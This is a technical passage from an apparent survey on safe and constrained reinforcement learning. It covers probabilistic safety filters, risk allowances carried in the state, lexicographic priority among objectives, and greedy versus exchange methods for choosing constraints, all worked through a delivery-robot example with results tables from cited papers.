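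The best value under such a filter is 9 − 2.5p, which ranges from 9 down to 6.5. All of these filters are saturated, so we can infer little from saturation alone about how much value the designer loses.

To approach a saturated filter, Heck and colleagues add permissions greedily:

1. Start with a filter that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next choice from a log of the policy's behavior, together with the history that led to it.
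3. Compute the probability of failure under the most dangerous policy that the filter would allow if it also permitted this choice.
4. If that probability is within the limit, add the permission. Otherwise, leave the filter as it was.
5. Return to step 2.

If the northern lane comes first in the log, the filter permits it, and the worst case rises from 0 to 0.5. The filter then rejects the southern lane, because adding it would raise the worst case to 1. The robot ends up with a value of 6.5, compared with 9 if the log is in the opposite order. The northern lane is worth only 1 more than the footpath, but it uses up the whole limit and so excludes the southern lane, which is worth 6 more than the footpath.

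The procedure never corrects this mistake, because further permissions can only raise the worst case. The designer would have to withdraw the northern permission before adding the southern one. Heck and colleagues suggest using another filter to decide which choices to consider early. Sorting the log by reward gained per unit of risk would also help here, but the procedure doesn't use rewards.

The same procedure can run online, starting without a log and adding permissions after each delivery. Heck and colleagues show that adding them during a delivery would be unsafe. On the first delivery, the whole limit would be unused, so the filter would allow the bike lane whichever side the order came from, and the robot would be certain to fail. If the filter adds permissions only after the delivery, it blocks the lane the first time and permits it from the next delivery on. For a policy that always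 proposes the bike lane, the side of the first order then determines whether the robot can eventually earn 9 or only 6.5.

### How much the filters allowed in tests

Heck and colleagues tested the filters on four models: a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a battery-powered device that has to serve requests, and two drone delivery tasks. The largest model has about 87,000 states. They used three agents for each model. A greedy agent ignored safety, a timid one had learned to prefer safe choices, and a third acted at random. They tested each agent with three limits on the probability of failure, all between 1% and 20%.

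The table gives some results for the greedy agent. Each cell shows the probability of failure, then the share of proposed actions that the filter allowed, both in percent. The threshold filter, an older method, blocks any single choice that would raise the lowest achievable probability of failure by more than a fixed amount. The memoryless filter is a greedy filter whose permissions depend only on the current state.

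| Filter | Corridor, limit 10% | Smaller drone task, limit 5% | Larger drone task, limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 / 100 | 24.0 / 100 | 91.2 / 100 |
| Safest actions only | 0 / 2.0 | 0 / 20.7 | 0 / 16.0 |
| Pessimistic | 0 / 2.0 | 0 / 20.7 | 0 / 16.0 |
| Optimistic | 10.1 / 20.9 | 23.4 / 81.3 | 58.6 / 96.7 |
| Threshold | 0 / 2.0 | 0.1 / 21.1 | 13.9 / 91.5 |
| Greedy, from a log | 10.0 / 20.2 | 5.0 / 25.9 | 20.0 / 74.3 |
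| Greedy, online | 10.0 / 20.4 | 4.9 / 25.4 | 19.7 / 73.3 |
| Greedy, memoryless | 0 / 2.0 | 0 / 20.8 | 0 / 16.0 |

In the corridor, the greedy filters allowed ten times as many actions as the filter that permits only the safest ones, and their probability of failure was almost exactly at the limit. The pessimistic filter did no better than the safest-actions filter on any model. The optimistic filter exceeded the limit by a wide margin on both drone tasks.

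On the larger drone task, the threshold filter allowed more actions than the greedy filters and led to fewer failures. But it doesn't guarantee that the probability of failure stays within the limit. On the battery task it blocked none of the greedy agent's actions, so the agent failed 47.9% of the time even when the limit was 1%.

The greedy filters that track history gained nothing for the random agent on the smaller drone task, probably because they tie permissions to exact histories that rarely recur. With a limit of 20%, they allowed 72.2% of its actions, the same as the basic filter, while the memoryless greedy filter allowed 81.2%. In the corridor, however, the memoryless filter lost everything that the other greedy filters had gained.

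Heck and colleagues measured how many actions each filter allowed, but not how much reward the agents earned. The tests therefore support the safety guarantees but don't show how close any agent came to the joint optimum.

### Making the remaining allowance part of the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy a way to declare which risks it intends to take. They add a number q to the state, the probability of failure that the policy may still incur from there. At the start, q equals the limit. With every choice, the policy also assigns an allowance q(s′) to each possible next state s′, subject to two conditions:

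Σ π(a) P(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q

q(s′) ≥ m(s′) for every next state s′

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and the sum runs over all actions and next states. The average allowance can't grow, and each state's allowance must be at least the lowest probability of failure achievable from that state. A forbidden state must have an allowance of 1.

At the depot, the robot has an allowance of 0.5. It can assign 0 to the north and 1 to the south, since 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. It may then take the bike lane if the order comes from the south, but must take the footpath if it comes from the north. This split has a value of 9. The robot can also assign 0.5 to each side. It then uses each lane half the time, for a value of 7.75. Because the split is part of the action, training can find the one with the highest value.

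When risks come one after another, the allowance shrinks as the policy uses it. In the example with three steps and a limit of 0.2, suppose the policy takes the first 10% risk and survives. The allowance falls to (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.111. The policy can't take the second risk, which would require an allowance of 0.19, but it can take the safe action, which requires only 0.1.

*Every policy in the enlarged model meets the limit.* The proof shows that the probability of failure from a state with allowance q is at most q. This is true before any steps, because the probability is 0 in an ordinary state and 1 in a forbidden state, whose allowance is 1. Suppose it is true for failures within n steps. The probability of failing within n + 1 steps is the average of the n-step probabilities over the next states. This is at most the average of their allowances, which is at most q. So the bound holds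 for any number of steps.

*The best policy in the enlarged model reaches the joint optimum.* Any policy that meets the limit can assign each next state an allowance equal to the policy's true probability of failing from there. These allowances satisfy both conditions, so the enlarged model contains a copy of every safe policy with the same reward.

The extra number also serves as a memory, which the policy may need because rewards are discounted but failures are not. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that, as a result, there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the original state.

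### Why the two results are compatible

The impossibility theorem concerns filters that must leave every safe policy unchanged. To reach the joint optimum, a filter only has to leave one best policy available. In the bike lane model, the saturated filter with p = 0 does this. Heck and colleagues show that for every safe policy, some saturated filter allows it. But choosing the right filter in advance requires knowing which policy is best.

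The method with allowances avoids this choice. The two policies that each use one bike lane now make different assignments at the depot, so the filter can distinguish them before the order arrives.

An existing policy that outputs only actions doesn't assign these allowances, so a designer can't just place it behind this filter. If the model is known, the designer can compute the policy's probability of failure from every state and use these probabilities as the allowances. This works only if the policy already meets the limit. Otherwise, the policy needs retraining in the enlarged model. A greedy filter works with the old policy unchanged, but may permit the wrong risks.

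### What the larger model costs in practice

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their method on six simulated tasks with limits from 0.1% to 5%. The method kept the agent within the limit throughout training and earned clearly more reward than CPO and a method with multipliers. It learned much more slowly than unfiltered training on two tasks in which the direct path to the goal led through lava. It also requires the transition probabilities to be known as far as they affect safety. If the designer can compute only an upper bound on m, the best value approaches the joint optimum as the bound becomes tighter, as long as some policy stays strictly within the limit.

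*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler filter. At each step, it allows an action if the probability of failing after it, with a cautious backup policy in control from then on, is below that step's limit. The step limits must add up to at most the overall limit. Dividing the overall limit equally among the steps is usually too strict, so the paper also considers updating the remaining limit as the run proceeds. Subtracting the whole future risk at each step would count the same risk repeatedly. In the three-step example, two safe actions would use up the limit of 0.2, because the unavoidable 10% risk at the end would count both times. The update therefore subtracts only the immediate risk and adjusts for the run having survived so far.

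The result is optimal only under the step limits. In the bike lane model, this rule would pass the same 0.5 to both sides instead of dividing it between them. Since a bike lane means certain failure, the filter would block both lanes, and the value would be 6 instead of 9.

Even so, the simpler filter earned more on all four tasks in a direct comparison by Goodall and Belardinelli:

| Task | Limit | Return with allowances | Return with step limits |
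|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 4% | −26.0 | −21.4 |
| Bridge crossing | 5% | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| Colored zones with bombs | 1% | 19.0 | 26.3 |
| Pacman | 1% | 0.966 | 0.995 |

They attribute this to the allowances, which give the agent a larger choice to make. That choice grows with the number of actions and next states, which makes training harder. On media streaming, the agent with allowances failed only 1% of the time and left most of its limit unused. The other agent failed 4.9% of the time, which was slightly over the limit but within the measurement error. The enlarged model is guaranteed to contain the best policy, but training may not find it.

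When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to estimate the lowest achievable risk. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does this for budgets on expected discounted cost. It proves that the cost exceeds the budget by at most 2Δ / (1 − γ), where Δ is the largest error in the estimates. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 allows an excess of up to 0.2, which would be large for a limit of 10%. The proof that the method preserves the optimum covers only deterministic environments.

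### When a second limit arrives

Changing the existing limit takes little work when the robot uses allowances. The lowest achievable risks depend on the forbidden states and the transitions but not on the limit, so the robot only has to start with a different allowance. It needs no retraining if its training covered that allowance.

A limit on a different kind of failure requires a second allowance and a new calculation of the lowest achievable risk. The old calculation remains correct for the old limit, but checking each allowance separately is no longer enough. For example, the only exits from the one-way lane are a loading yard and a tram stop, and the city might now let the robot use each exit on at most 5% of deliveries. At the end of the lane, the lowest achievable probability of using each exit is 0, because the robot can take the other one. But it has to use one of them, so the two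 allowances there must add up to at least 1. The robot can therefore enter the lane on at most 10% of deliveries, and to reach 10% it has to divide them evenly between the exits. Separate checks would allow it to enter on every delivery. The designer has to compute which pairs of allowances a single policy can meet, and then train the policy again with both.

A policy that must meet several requirements may also need more memory. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives an example of two requirements that are easy to meet separately, but a policy needs both memory and randomness to meet them together. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) studies requirements on the probability of reaching several sets of target states. If a run can't leave a target once it gets there, policies without memory are enough, and an algorithm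 can find one in polynomial time. Otherwise, the memory a policy needs can grow exponentially with the number of requirements. For example, a robot that keeps driving after a failure may have to remember which kinds of failure have already occurred.

With a greedy filter, the designer has to test every old permission against the new limit, check that the fallback actions respect both limits, and retest the old rejections. Suppose the filter has permitted the southern bike lane and rejected the northern one, and the city then closes the southern lane completely. If the designer only withdraws the southern permission, the value drops to 6. Retesting the northern lane shows that it now fits within the limit, and permitting it raises the value to 6.5, the new joint optimum.

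## Adding requirements in order of priority

A budget or a probability limit needs a number. A designer who wants the robot to disturb as few people as possible may have no number in mind, only a view on whether this matters more or less than the delivery. Lexicographic optimization needs only that ranking. It maximizes the highest-ranked objective, then maximizes the next one among the policies that remain, and so on down the list. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write the policies that remain after stage i as

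Πᵢ = { π in Πᵢ₋₁ : max Jᵢ − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ }

Here Π₀ contains all policies, Jᵢ(π) is the expected total of objective i, the maximum is over Πᵢ₋₁, and εᵢ is a tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, only policies that achieve the maximum remain.

### Task first or safety first

Suppose the plaza and the arcade are both open, and the designer wants fewer pedestrians to have to step aside.

| Route | Value | Pedestrians who step aside |
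|---|---|---|
| Plaza | 81 | 2 |
| Arcade | 81 | 1 |
| Main Street | 72.9 | 0.5 |
| Alley | 65.6 | 0.5 |

If the task ranks first, the plaza and the arcade remain after the first stage, and the robot takes the arcade. It keeps its full value of 81, because safety only breaks ties. This also means that a limit of one pedestrian or more would leave the value at 81, and any tighter limit would lower it.

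If safety ranks first, Main Street and the alley remain, and the robot takes Main Street, for a value of 72.9. This route is the joint optimum for a budget of 0.5, the tightest that any policy can meet. The designer doesn't need to know that budget beforehand, which Skalse and colleagues consider an advantage over setting a constraint.

Unlike the order in which constraints arrive, the ranking is part of the problem, so changing it can change the best policy.

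### Why exact ties can be handled one at a time

In an ordinary MDP, a policy is optimal exactly when it chooses an optimal action in every state it reaches. Let V(s) be the optimal value of state s and Q(s, a) the value of taking action a there and acting optimally afterward. A policy π that starts in s₀ then falls short of the optimum by

V(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

Each term in the sum is the value lost by taking one action. No term can be negative, so the total is zero only if no action the policy might take loses value.

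The designer can therefore find the optimal policies by deleting the suboptimal actions in each state, since any policy that uses only the remaining actions is optimal. These actions form a smaller MDP, in which the designer can optimize the next objective the same way. At the depot, heading for the plaza and heading for the arcade are both worth 81, so in the task stage the designer keeps both and deletes Main Street. In the pedestrian stage, the designer deletes the plaza. Adding a requirement at the bottom of the ranking takes one more round of deletion and doesn't change the value of any higher-ranked objective.

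Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that, when objectives are ranked, a policy is optimal from every starting state if and only if it takes a lexicographically best action in every state. Some deterministic policy is therefore optimal wherever the robot starts. With a budget instead of a ranking, such a policy may not exist.

The theorem assumes discounting. Without it, waiting one step before a delivery does not reduce the robot's total reward, so the deletion would not remove the waiting action and the robot might wait forever.

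Some objectives also need a larger state. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) covers problems in which the highest-ranked objective is the largest single cost in a run. Its algorithm stores the largest cost so far in the state, then deletes actions one objective at a time.

### How small tolerances add up

Exact ties can be rare, so a designer may want to keep actions that are nearly as good as the best one. But a small tolerance can allow a large total loss. Skalse and colleagues prove that a tolerance of δ per step allows a total loss of up to δ / (1 − γ), and they give a one-state example that reaches this bound.

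Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the tolerance is 0.1. The robot has two actions, one that earns a reward of 0.1 and one that earns nothing, and both leave it in the same state. Always taking the rewarded action gives a return of 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. Taking the unrewarded action once and the rewarded action from then on gives 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, which is within the tolerance, so the deletion step removes neither action. If the unrewarded action is better for a lower-ranked objective, the robot takes it at every step and the return falls from 10 to 0.

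The test for each action assumes that the robot will act optimally from the next step on, but the same tolerance applies at the next step too, so losses can add up. To guarantee a total loss of at most 0.1, the designer would have to set the tolerance per step to 0.001. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that tolerances small enough for such guarantees are generally too tight to express what users want.

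A single tolerance for the whole policy prevents the loss from accumulating. However, the designer can no longer delete actions state by state, because the tolerance is now a budget on lost value, and any loss in one state leaves less for the others. If the best task value is 81 and the designer accepts a loss of 5, the next stage has to minimize pedestrians while keeping the task value at 76 or higher. In a known finite model, the linear program for budgets solves this exactly.

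### Learning ranked objectives by trial and error

Skalse and colleagues give two families of learning algorithms. The value-based family learns a separate table of action values for each objective. In each state, it keeps the actions whose values are within a tolerance τ of the best for the highest-ranked objective, then applies the same test to the remaining actions for the next objective. When it updates the values for an objective, it considers only the actions that passed the test for every higher-ranked objective.

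The tolerance has to be positive because the estimates for tied actions differ slightly during learning. If the estimates for the plaza and the arcade are 80.97 and 81.02, a tolerance of zero would delete the plaza by accident. The tolerance also has to be smaller than any real difference, such as the 8.1 between the arcade and Main Street. The algorithm then converges to a lexicographically optimal policy, provided that the model is finite, rewards are bounded, future rewards are discounted or every run ends, the learning rates shrink suitably, and the robot keeps trying every action in every state. (The published condition requires τ to be smaller than the difference between any two action values, which is impossible when two actions tie. The proof needs only the smallest nonzero difference.)

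Designers usually don't know that difference in advance. For any positive tolerance, Skalse and colleagues prove that the two highest-ranked objectives each end up at most τ / (1 − γ) below their lexicographic optimum. They also show that no such guarantee is possible for the third objective or any below it without further assumptions, because a slightly different choice for the second objective can lead to actions with any value at all for the third.

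The policy-based algorithms adjust a network directly and use multipliers to hold the higher-ranked objectives near their best values. Multipliers require some policy that satisfies the constraints with room to spare, but no policy can exceed the best value, so the algorithms allow a small tolerance that shrinks to zero during training. Skalse and colleagues prove that these algorithms inherit the convergence guarantee, whether local or global, of the single-objective method they build on.

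They compared their algorithms with three methods for constrained learning on three tasks, with ten runs per task. The lexicographic algorithms ranked safety first.

- On a pole-balancing task with a safe region for the cart, most methods learned quite safe policies. Among these, the value-based algorithm earned the most, about as much as unconstrained learning. The policy-based algorithms reduced the cost more aggressively and earned less.
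- In a grid with unsafe squares and random slips, the value-based algorithm was the safest but never earned any reward. The policy-based algorithms were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned the most.
- At a busy intersection, every method had about as many collisions as a random driver, but they still learned to increase their reward.

Skalse and colleagues describe the intersection result as failing gracefully, because the algorithms improve the second objective when the first is too difficult. This is a doubtful advantage when the first objective is safety, because a ranking has no minimum standard and the robot can get better at its task while remaining unsafe.

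### A slack that allows a detour also allows endless waiting

Earlier work used fixed thresholds instead of tolerances. Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which dates from 1998, treats all actions whose value reaches the threshold as equally good. Li and Czarnecki (2018) warn in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting policies can be arbitrarily bad even when a policy that meets the threshold exists. For their simulated car, they instead allowed actions whose value was within a fixed slack of the best action's value in each state.

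Tercan and Prabhu show that both versions can fail on a very small maze. The robot starts two cells below its goal, with a bad tile in between. Driving straight to the goal takes two moves and crosses the tile, while a detour takes four moves and avoids it. Reaching the goal ranks first and avoiding the tile ranks second. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and γ = 0.9.

1. At the start, driving straight up is worth 90 and beginning the detour is worth 72.9. The slack has to be at least 17.1 to allow the detour.
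2. In the last cell of the detour, moving to the goal is worth 100. Driving into the outer wall leaves the robot where it is and is worth 90. The slack has to be less than 10 to forbid this.

No slack meets both conditions. With a slack of 17.1, the robot can take the detour and then drive into the wall forever, because neither action in the last cell touches the bad tile. Tercan and Prabhu show that a suitable slack exists only if γ is below about 0.62, but designers usually choose values close to 1.

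A fixed threshold causes a different mistake. Discounting lowers the value of every move except the last, so only the last move can reach the threshold. Until then, the robot chooses moves based only on the goal and drives straight across the bad tile.

Another of their mazes has four rows of bad tiles, and avoiding each row takes two extra moves. The first and last rows carry a higher penalty than the middle two, so a designer might want to avoid only the first and last. With the same numbers, avoiding the last row lowers the discounted return by 17.1, and avoiding the row before it lowers the return by 13.9. The second loss is smaller because that detour is further from the goal, so its effect is discounted more. Any slack that allows the policy to avoid the last row therefore also allows it to avoid the less important row before it.

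### Judging the policy as a whole

When the higher-ranked objective is a cost that builds up over time, Tercan and Prabhu suggest adding the remaining budget to the state. In their example, a driver with a fixed budget for tolls wants the most enjoyable trip. They prove that the enlarged problem, which has a single reward, ranks all trips in the same order as the original. With several ranked constraints, the designer must first find out how many can be met together, for instance by adding them in order of priority until no policy meets them all. But a learning algorithm may be unable to distinguish an impossible problem from a slow one.

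Their main remedy is to train the policy on its total values instead of testing single actions. Each update improves the highest-ranked objective that is still below its threshold. If this would harm a higher-ranked objective, they change the update's direction.

Suppose safety improves in the direction (0, 1) and task performance improves in the direction (1, −1). A standard projection removes the part of the task update that reduces safety and leaves (1, 0), which has no effect on safety for very small steps. The larger steps used in practice can still reduce safety if its value curves downward. Tercan and Prabhu therefore tilt the update toward safety by an angle Δ. With Δ = 10°, the update becomes about (0.80, 0.14), which improves both objectives.

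Sufficiently small updates provably never lower a higher-ranked objective if all the objectives are concave, but a policy's value is generally not concave in the network's weights. Training was unreliable in the experiments. On a maze, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time when avoiding bad tiles ranked first, but only 4 of 10 did when reaching the goal ranked first. On another test with six objectives, both the standard projection and thresholded Q-learning failed, while the tilted projection worked if Δ was chosen well.

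*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard projection but changes the training schedule. Training can stall when no direction improves one objective without harming those above it. For each update, the method therefore draws a random number N and trains on only the top N objectives, removing the lowest-ranked one if no useful direction exists. It needs no thresholds, and in a two-dimensional navigation task it outperformed both Tercan and Prabhu's method and a policy-based algorithm from Skalse and colleagues.

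### Placing a new requirement above a trained task

A new safety requirement usually ranks above the task the robot has already learned. The designer then has to repeat the task stage, because the old action values are out of date.

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, reuse as much of the old training as possible by learning action values for each objective separately. The values for the new requirement determine which actions are close enough to its optimum, and the robot then chooses among these using its old task values. This combination works without further training.

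They tested it on a robot that had to reach a goal at the top of an area containing an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. Under the combined policy, the robot never hit the obstacle, but from some starting positions it drove into the U and stayed there. The policy's task values were still those for a robot that could drive through the obstacle, which is the same problem that trapped the delivery robot at the closed corner.

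Rietz and colleagues then retrained the task values using only the allowed actions. They didn't need new experience, because the old recordings still showed correctly where each action led and what reward it received. After retraining, the robot left the U or avoided it, and performed about as well as a path planner. Compared with several other learning methods, theirs was the only one that kept collisions at zero while learning to reach the goal. It received less task reward than some of the others, which let the robot drive through the obstacle. The method also worked on a simulated robot arm with nine control inputs.

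For finite models, Rietz and colleagues prove that retraining converges to the best policy within the allowed actions. Their measure of the best policy includes a bonus for varied behavior, which helps the algorithm find many acceptable actions but can move the result away from the joint optimum. Designers also have to set the tolerances by hand.

Training one stage to completion before starting the next can be infeasible for large networks, as *SPA* (2025) notes for language models. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead alternates between reducing costs and increasing reward in the same network, using only recorded data. If there are several ranked costs, it reduces the most important one first. Because the reward phase can undo the safety training, it adds a multiplier that penalizes cost above a limit. The method therefore treats all policies within the limit as safe enough,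 which is closer to a budget than to strict priority. Yang and colleagues report fewer violations and better task performance than other constrained methods that learn from recorded data. However, the learned policy has to stay close to the one that produced the data, so the method may not find the best safe policy.

### When strict priority is justified

Shakerinava and colleagues derive strict priority from assumptions about preferences. Standard expected utility theory has four axioms for comparing lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes:

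- Completeness: any two lotteries can be compared.
- Transitivity: a lottery that is at least as good as a second, which is at least as good as a third, is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if one lottery lies between two others in preference, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.

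Together, these axioms imply that a single number can represent the value of each outcome. Without the continuity axiom, each outcome may need a list of numbers, compared in order.

Shakerinava and colleagues keep continuity for safe outcomes but add an axiom called Safety First, under which a lottery with any chance of a specified disaster is worse than every lottery with no such chance. Their theorem shows that an agent with these preferences ranks lotteries first by the probability of disaster, and by expected reward only when those probabilities are equal. Someone who accepts the axioms and believes that no reward can justify any added risk of disaster should therefore use strict priority.

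But few people hold this belief about everyday risks. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends strict priority for some instructions but points out that a literal rule against killing might forbid a robot to drive, since driving always carries some risk. The delivery robot has a milder version of the problem. Suppose a canal path takes 20 moves and makes 0.49 pedestrians step aside on average. If safety comes first, the robot has to take the canal path instead of Main Street. The value it achieves then falls from 72.9 to 13.5, while only one fewer pedestrian has to step aside per hundred deliveries.

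If the robot learns the pedestrian counts from experience, its estimates for Main Street and the alley will rarely be exactly equal. A small error can then make the robot take the alley and lose 7.3 in value with no gain in safety. A tolerance for small differences would restore the tie, but those differences could add up over many steps.

Strict priority works best when many policies are exactly equally safe. With an avoidance constraint, every policy that stays in the largest safe set has a failure probability of zero, which leaves several policies to choose from when optimizing the task. Shakerinava and colleagues note that strict priority and a risk limit of zero give the same result in this case. Strict priority can also suit a shutdown command, because a robot can often obey it completely.

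When zero risk is impossible, the designer can use the safety stage to find the lowest achievable risk and then set a limit slightly above it. In the canal example, the lowest average is 0.49 pedestrians. A limit of 0.5 allows Main Street again and restores the value to 72.9. The designer must still choose a number, but can now do so knowing what is achievable.

A large enough penalty can also reproduce strict priority in a known finite model. With the original four routes, the robot chooses Main Street if the penalty is above 16.2 per pedestrian, and the arcade if the penalty is positive but smaller. Once the canal path is available, the safety-first result requires a penalty above about 5,900. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. They also consider strict priority appropriate only when objectives can't be traded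 off against each other, which they say may be uncommon in practice.

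## Choosing which constraints to add by greedy and exchange methods

A designer with many requirements may have to choose among them for several reasons. The list may be too long to solve in one program, even though the final policy must satisfy every constraint. A rule may allow several ways to comply, so the designer has to pick one. Or no policy may meet all the requirements, and the designer wants the most valuable set that one policy can meet. A greedy method takes the item that looks best at each step and never reverses a choice, while an exchange method can also drop items it took earlier.

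### Solving with only the constraints that matter

Suppose a city sets a noise limit at each of 10,000 addresses. The linear program would need 10,000 budget rows, most of which have no effect on the best policy. The designer can start with a short working list instead:

1. Solve the linear program with only the budgets on the list.
2. Drop the budgets that the resulting policy meets with room to spare.
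3. Check the policy against every budget, including those not on the list. If it exceeds none by more than a tolerance η, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the budget it exceeds most and return to step 1.

The three-route problem has a market budget of 0.5 and a hospital budget of 0.2, and the noise rule limits market crossings to 60% of deliveries. The designer might start with the noise rule.

| Working list | Shares of A, B, C | Value | Dropped | Exceeded most |
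|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 9.2 | None | Hospital, by 0.2 |
| Noise, hospital | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 8.4 | None | Market, by 0.1 |
| Noise, hospital, market | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 7.8 | Noise | None |

The method ends at the joint optimum of 7.8, because an optimal policy for a shorter list of constraints is also optimal for the full list if it meets every budget on the full list. With a positive tolerance, the value is still at least the joint optimum, but the policy may exceed some budgets by up to η. A designer who can't accept these violations can tighten every budget by η before starting.

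Dropping slack budgets is safe because policies can be mixed. Suppose some policy did better once a slack budget was gone. Mixing a small share of it into the current policy would raise the value and still meet the slack budget, so the current policy would not have been optimal. The value therefore never rises between rounds. Each time it falls, the working list is one the method has not used before, and a finite set of budgets has finitely many lists, so the value can fall only finitely many times. If a tie leaves the value unchanged, the designer should stop dropping budgets until it falls again, to prevent cycling.

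Without mixing, the argument fails. If the robot has to take the same route on every delivery, the market budget rules out A and the robot takes B. It never crosses the market, so the market budget looks slack, but if that budget were dropped, the robot would go back to A.

The working list can stay short because only a few budgets determine the optimum. The three shares must add up to one, which leaves two free quantities, so two budgets are always enough to fix the best value, however many the city passes. In general, the number of budgets needed is at most the number of states times one less than the number of actions. Rawat's factory has 18 states and 8 actions, so it needs at most 126 limits, even if the regulator sets a million. The designer doesn't know in advance which ones are needed, but the method finds them.

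The main drawback is that every policy before the last one breaks some constraint. A designer who stops early has an upper bound on the joint optimum, such as 8.4, but no usable policy.

### A limit at every point on a map

Zhang and colleagues apply this approach to MDPs with infinitely many budgets, such as one for every point y in a region:

C(π, y) ≤ d(y) for every y

Here C(π, y) is the expected total pollution that policy π causes at y, and d(y) is the limit there. Nobody can check every point, so step 3 is itself an optimization problem of finding the point where the policy exceeds its limit most. Zhang and colleagues use random search for this, or gradient ascent if the excess is a concave function of the location. They took their algorithm from the literature on exchange methods, but as published it adds budgets without ever dropping any.

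The method stops after finitely many rounds if the amount by which cost exceeds its limit changes by at most L per unit of distance between points. The current policy meets the limits at all the points on the list, so any point where it exceeds the limit by more than the tolerance η must be at least η/L away from all of them. Only finitely many points fit into a bounded region at that spacing. On a two-dimensional map, halving the tolerance can quadruple the number of rounds, and each extra dimension doubles that factor.

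Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed grid of points would give the same worst-case guarantee. They suspect that their bound is loose, since their method did much better than a grid in practice. Their guarantee on the amount of data needed to estimate the transition probabilities is the same for one constraint as for infinitely many, because the costs are known.

In the first experiment, several sewage outfalls share a region and only one is active at a time. Switching between them is costly, but leaving one on for too long pollutes the area around it. With nine checkpoints each, the adaptive method's policy violated the pollution limits far less than the fixed grid's policy. The adaptive method also reached a given accuracy in less time, although it had to solve several linear programs instead of one. It needed far fewer constraints, and the dual simplex method could restart from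 the previous solution each time.

For problems too large for a linear program, Zhang and colleagues train a policy directly. Before each update, they look for the limit that the policy exceeds most. If the excess is within the tolerance, the update increases reward. Otherwise, it reduces the excess. They tested this on a simulated ship whose most direct route passes an ecologically sensitive point, where the pollution limits are strictest. The trained network found an efficient route within the limits. The same kind of training with a fixed grid of 1,000 points did not find a permitted route, although each update took about as long.

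### When a rule allows more than one repair

Some rules let the designer choose which constraint to add. Suppose a school wants a robot kept off either street X or street Y, so that children have one quiet way home, and a clinic wants it kept off either Y or Z. Closing X to the robot lowers the policy's value by 1, closing Y by 2 and closing Z by 1.5. Assume these losses are additive.

A designer who handles the rules one at a time and always picks the repair with the smallest loss closes X for the school and Z for the clinic, for a total loss of 2.5. Closing Y alone satisfies both rules for a loss of 2. The table also includes the case where closing Z causes a loss of 5.

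| Loss from closing Z | School rule first | Clinic rule first | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | X, then Z: 2.5 | Z, then X: 2.5 | Y: 2 |
| 5 | X, then Y: 3 | Y: 2 | Y: 2 |

When Z costs 5, the order of the rules matters, and a designer who tries both orders finds the best repair. When Z costs 1.5, both orders give the same suboptimal repair, so agreement between orders is not evidence that a repair is optimal.

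Dropping redundant closures fixes only one of these cases. With X and Y closed, X no longer needs to be closed, and reopening it reduces the loss from 3 to 2. With X and Z closed, each closure is the only one that satisfies one of the rules, so the designer can't reopen either. An exchange step solves this second case by first closing Y, which raises the loss by 2, and then reopening X and Z, which lowers it by 2.5.

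The loss from never exchanging can be large. Suppose each of ten rules can be satisfied by a separate repair that adds 1 to the loss, or all ten by a single closure that adds 1.1. The greedy designer chooses the separate repair every time because 1 is less than 1.1, for a total loss of 10. A designer who has all the rules at the start can instead choose the closure with the lowest loss per rule satisfied, which here is the shared one. The greedy safety filter for probability limits failed in a similar way when it used its whole allowance on the northern bike lane, because it never withdrew a permission.

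Exchanging one closure at a time doesn't always reach the optimum either. Suppose closing street P, Q or R adds 1 to the loss, and closing S or T adds 1.2. Each of P, Q and R shares a rule with each of S and T, and each of these six rules requires closing at least one of its two streets. The greedy designer closes P, Q and R, for a loss of 3. Adding S makes none of them redundant, because each is still needed for its rule with T. Closing only S and T would satisfy all six rules at a loss of 2.4, but the designer only finds this by adding both before dropping the other three.

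Linear programs don't have this difficulty, because the average of two permitted policies is also permitted. An either-or rule breaks that property, because a robot that avoids street X on half its deliveries and street Y on the other half uses both streets. With few streets, the designer can try every combination, but 20 streets have about a million combinations, and if the losses interact, the designer must solve the MDP again for each one.

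### Choosing requirements that can be met together

Suppose the robot may take at most 10 minutes longer than on its fastest route, and residents ask for three detours. Avoiding a park adds 10 minutes and is worth 3 to the city. Avoiding a playground and avoiding a nursing home each add 5 minutes and are each worth 2. A greedy designer accepts the most valuable request first, so the detour around the park uses up all the extra time and the total value is 3. Accepting the other two requests instead gives a total of 4.

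Whether greedy selection works depends on which sets of requirements a single policy can meet together. We call these sets admissible. A finite collection of items is an independence system if the empty set is admissible and every subset of an admissible set is admissible. Requirements on a policy always form an independence system if some policy exists, because a policy that meets a set of requirements also meets every subset of it.

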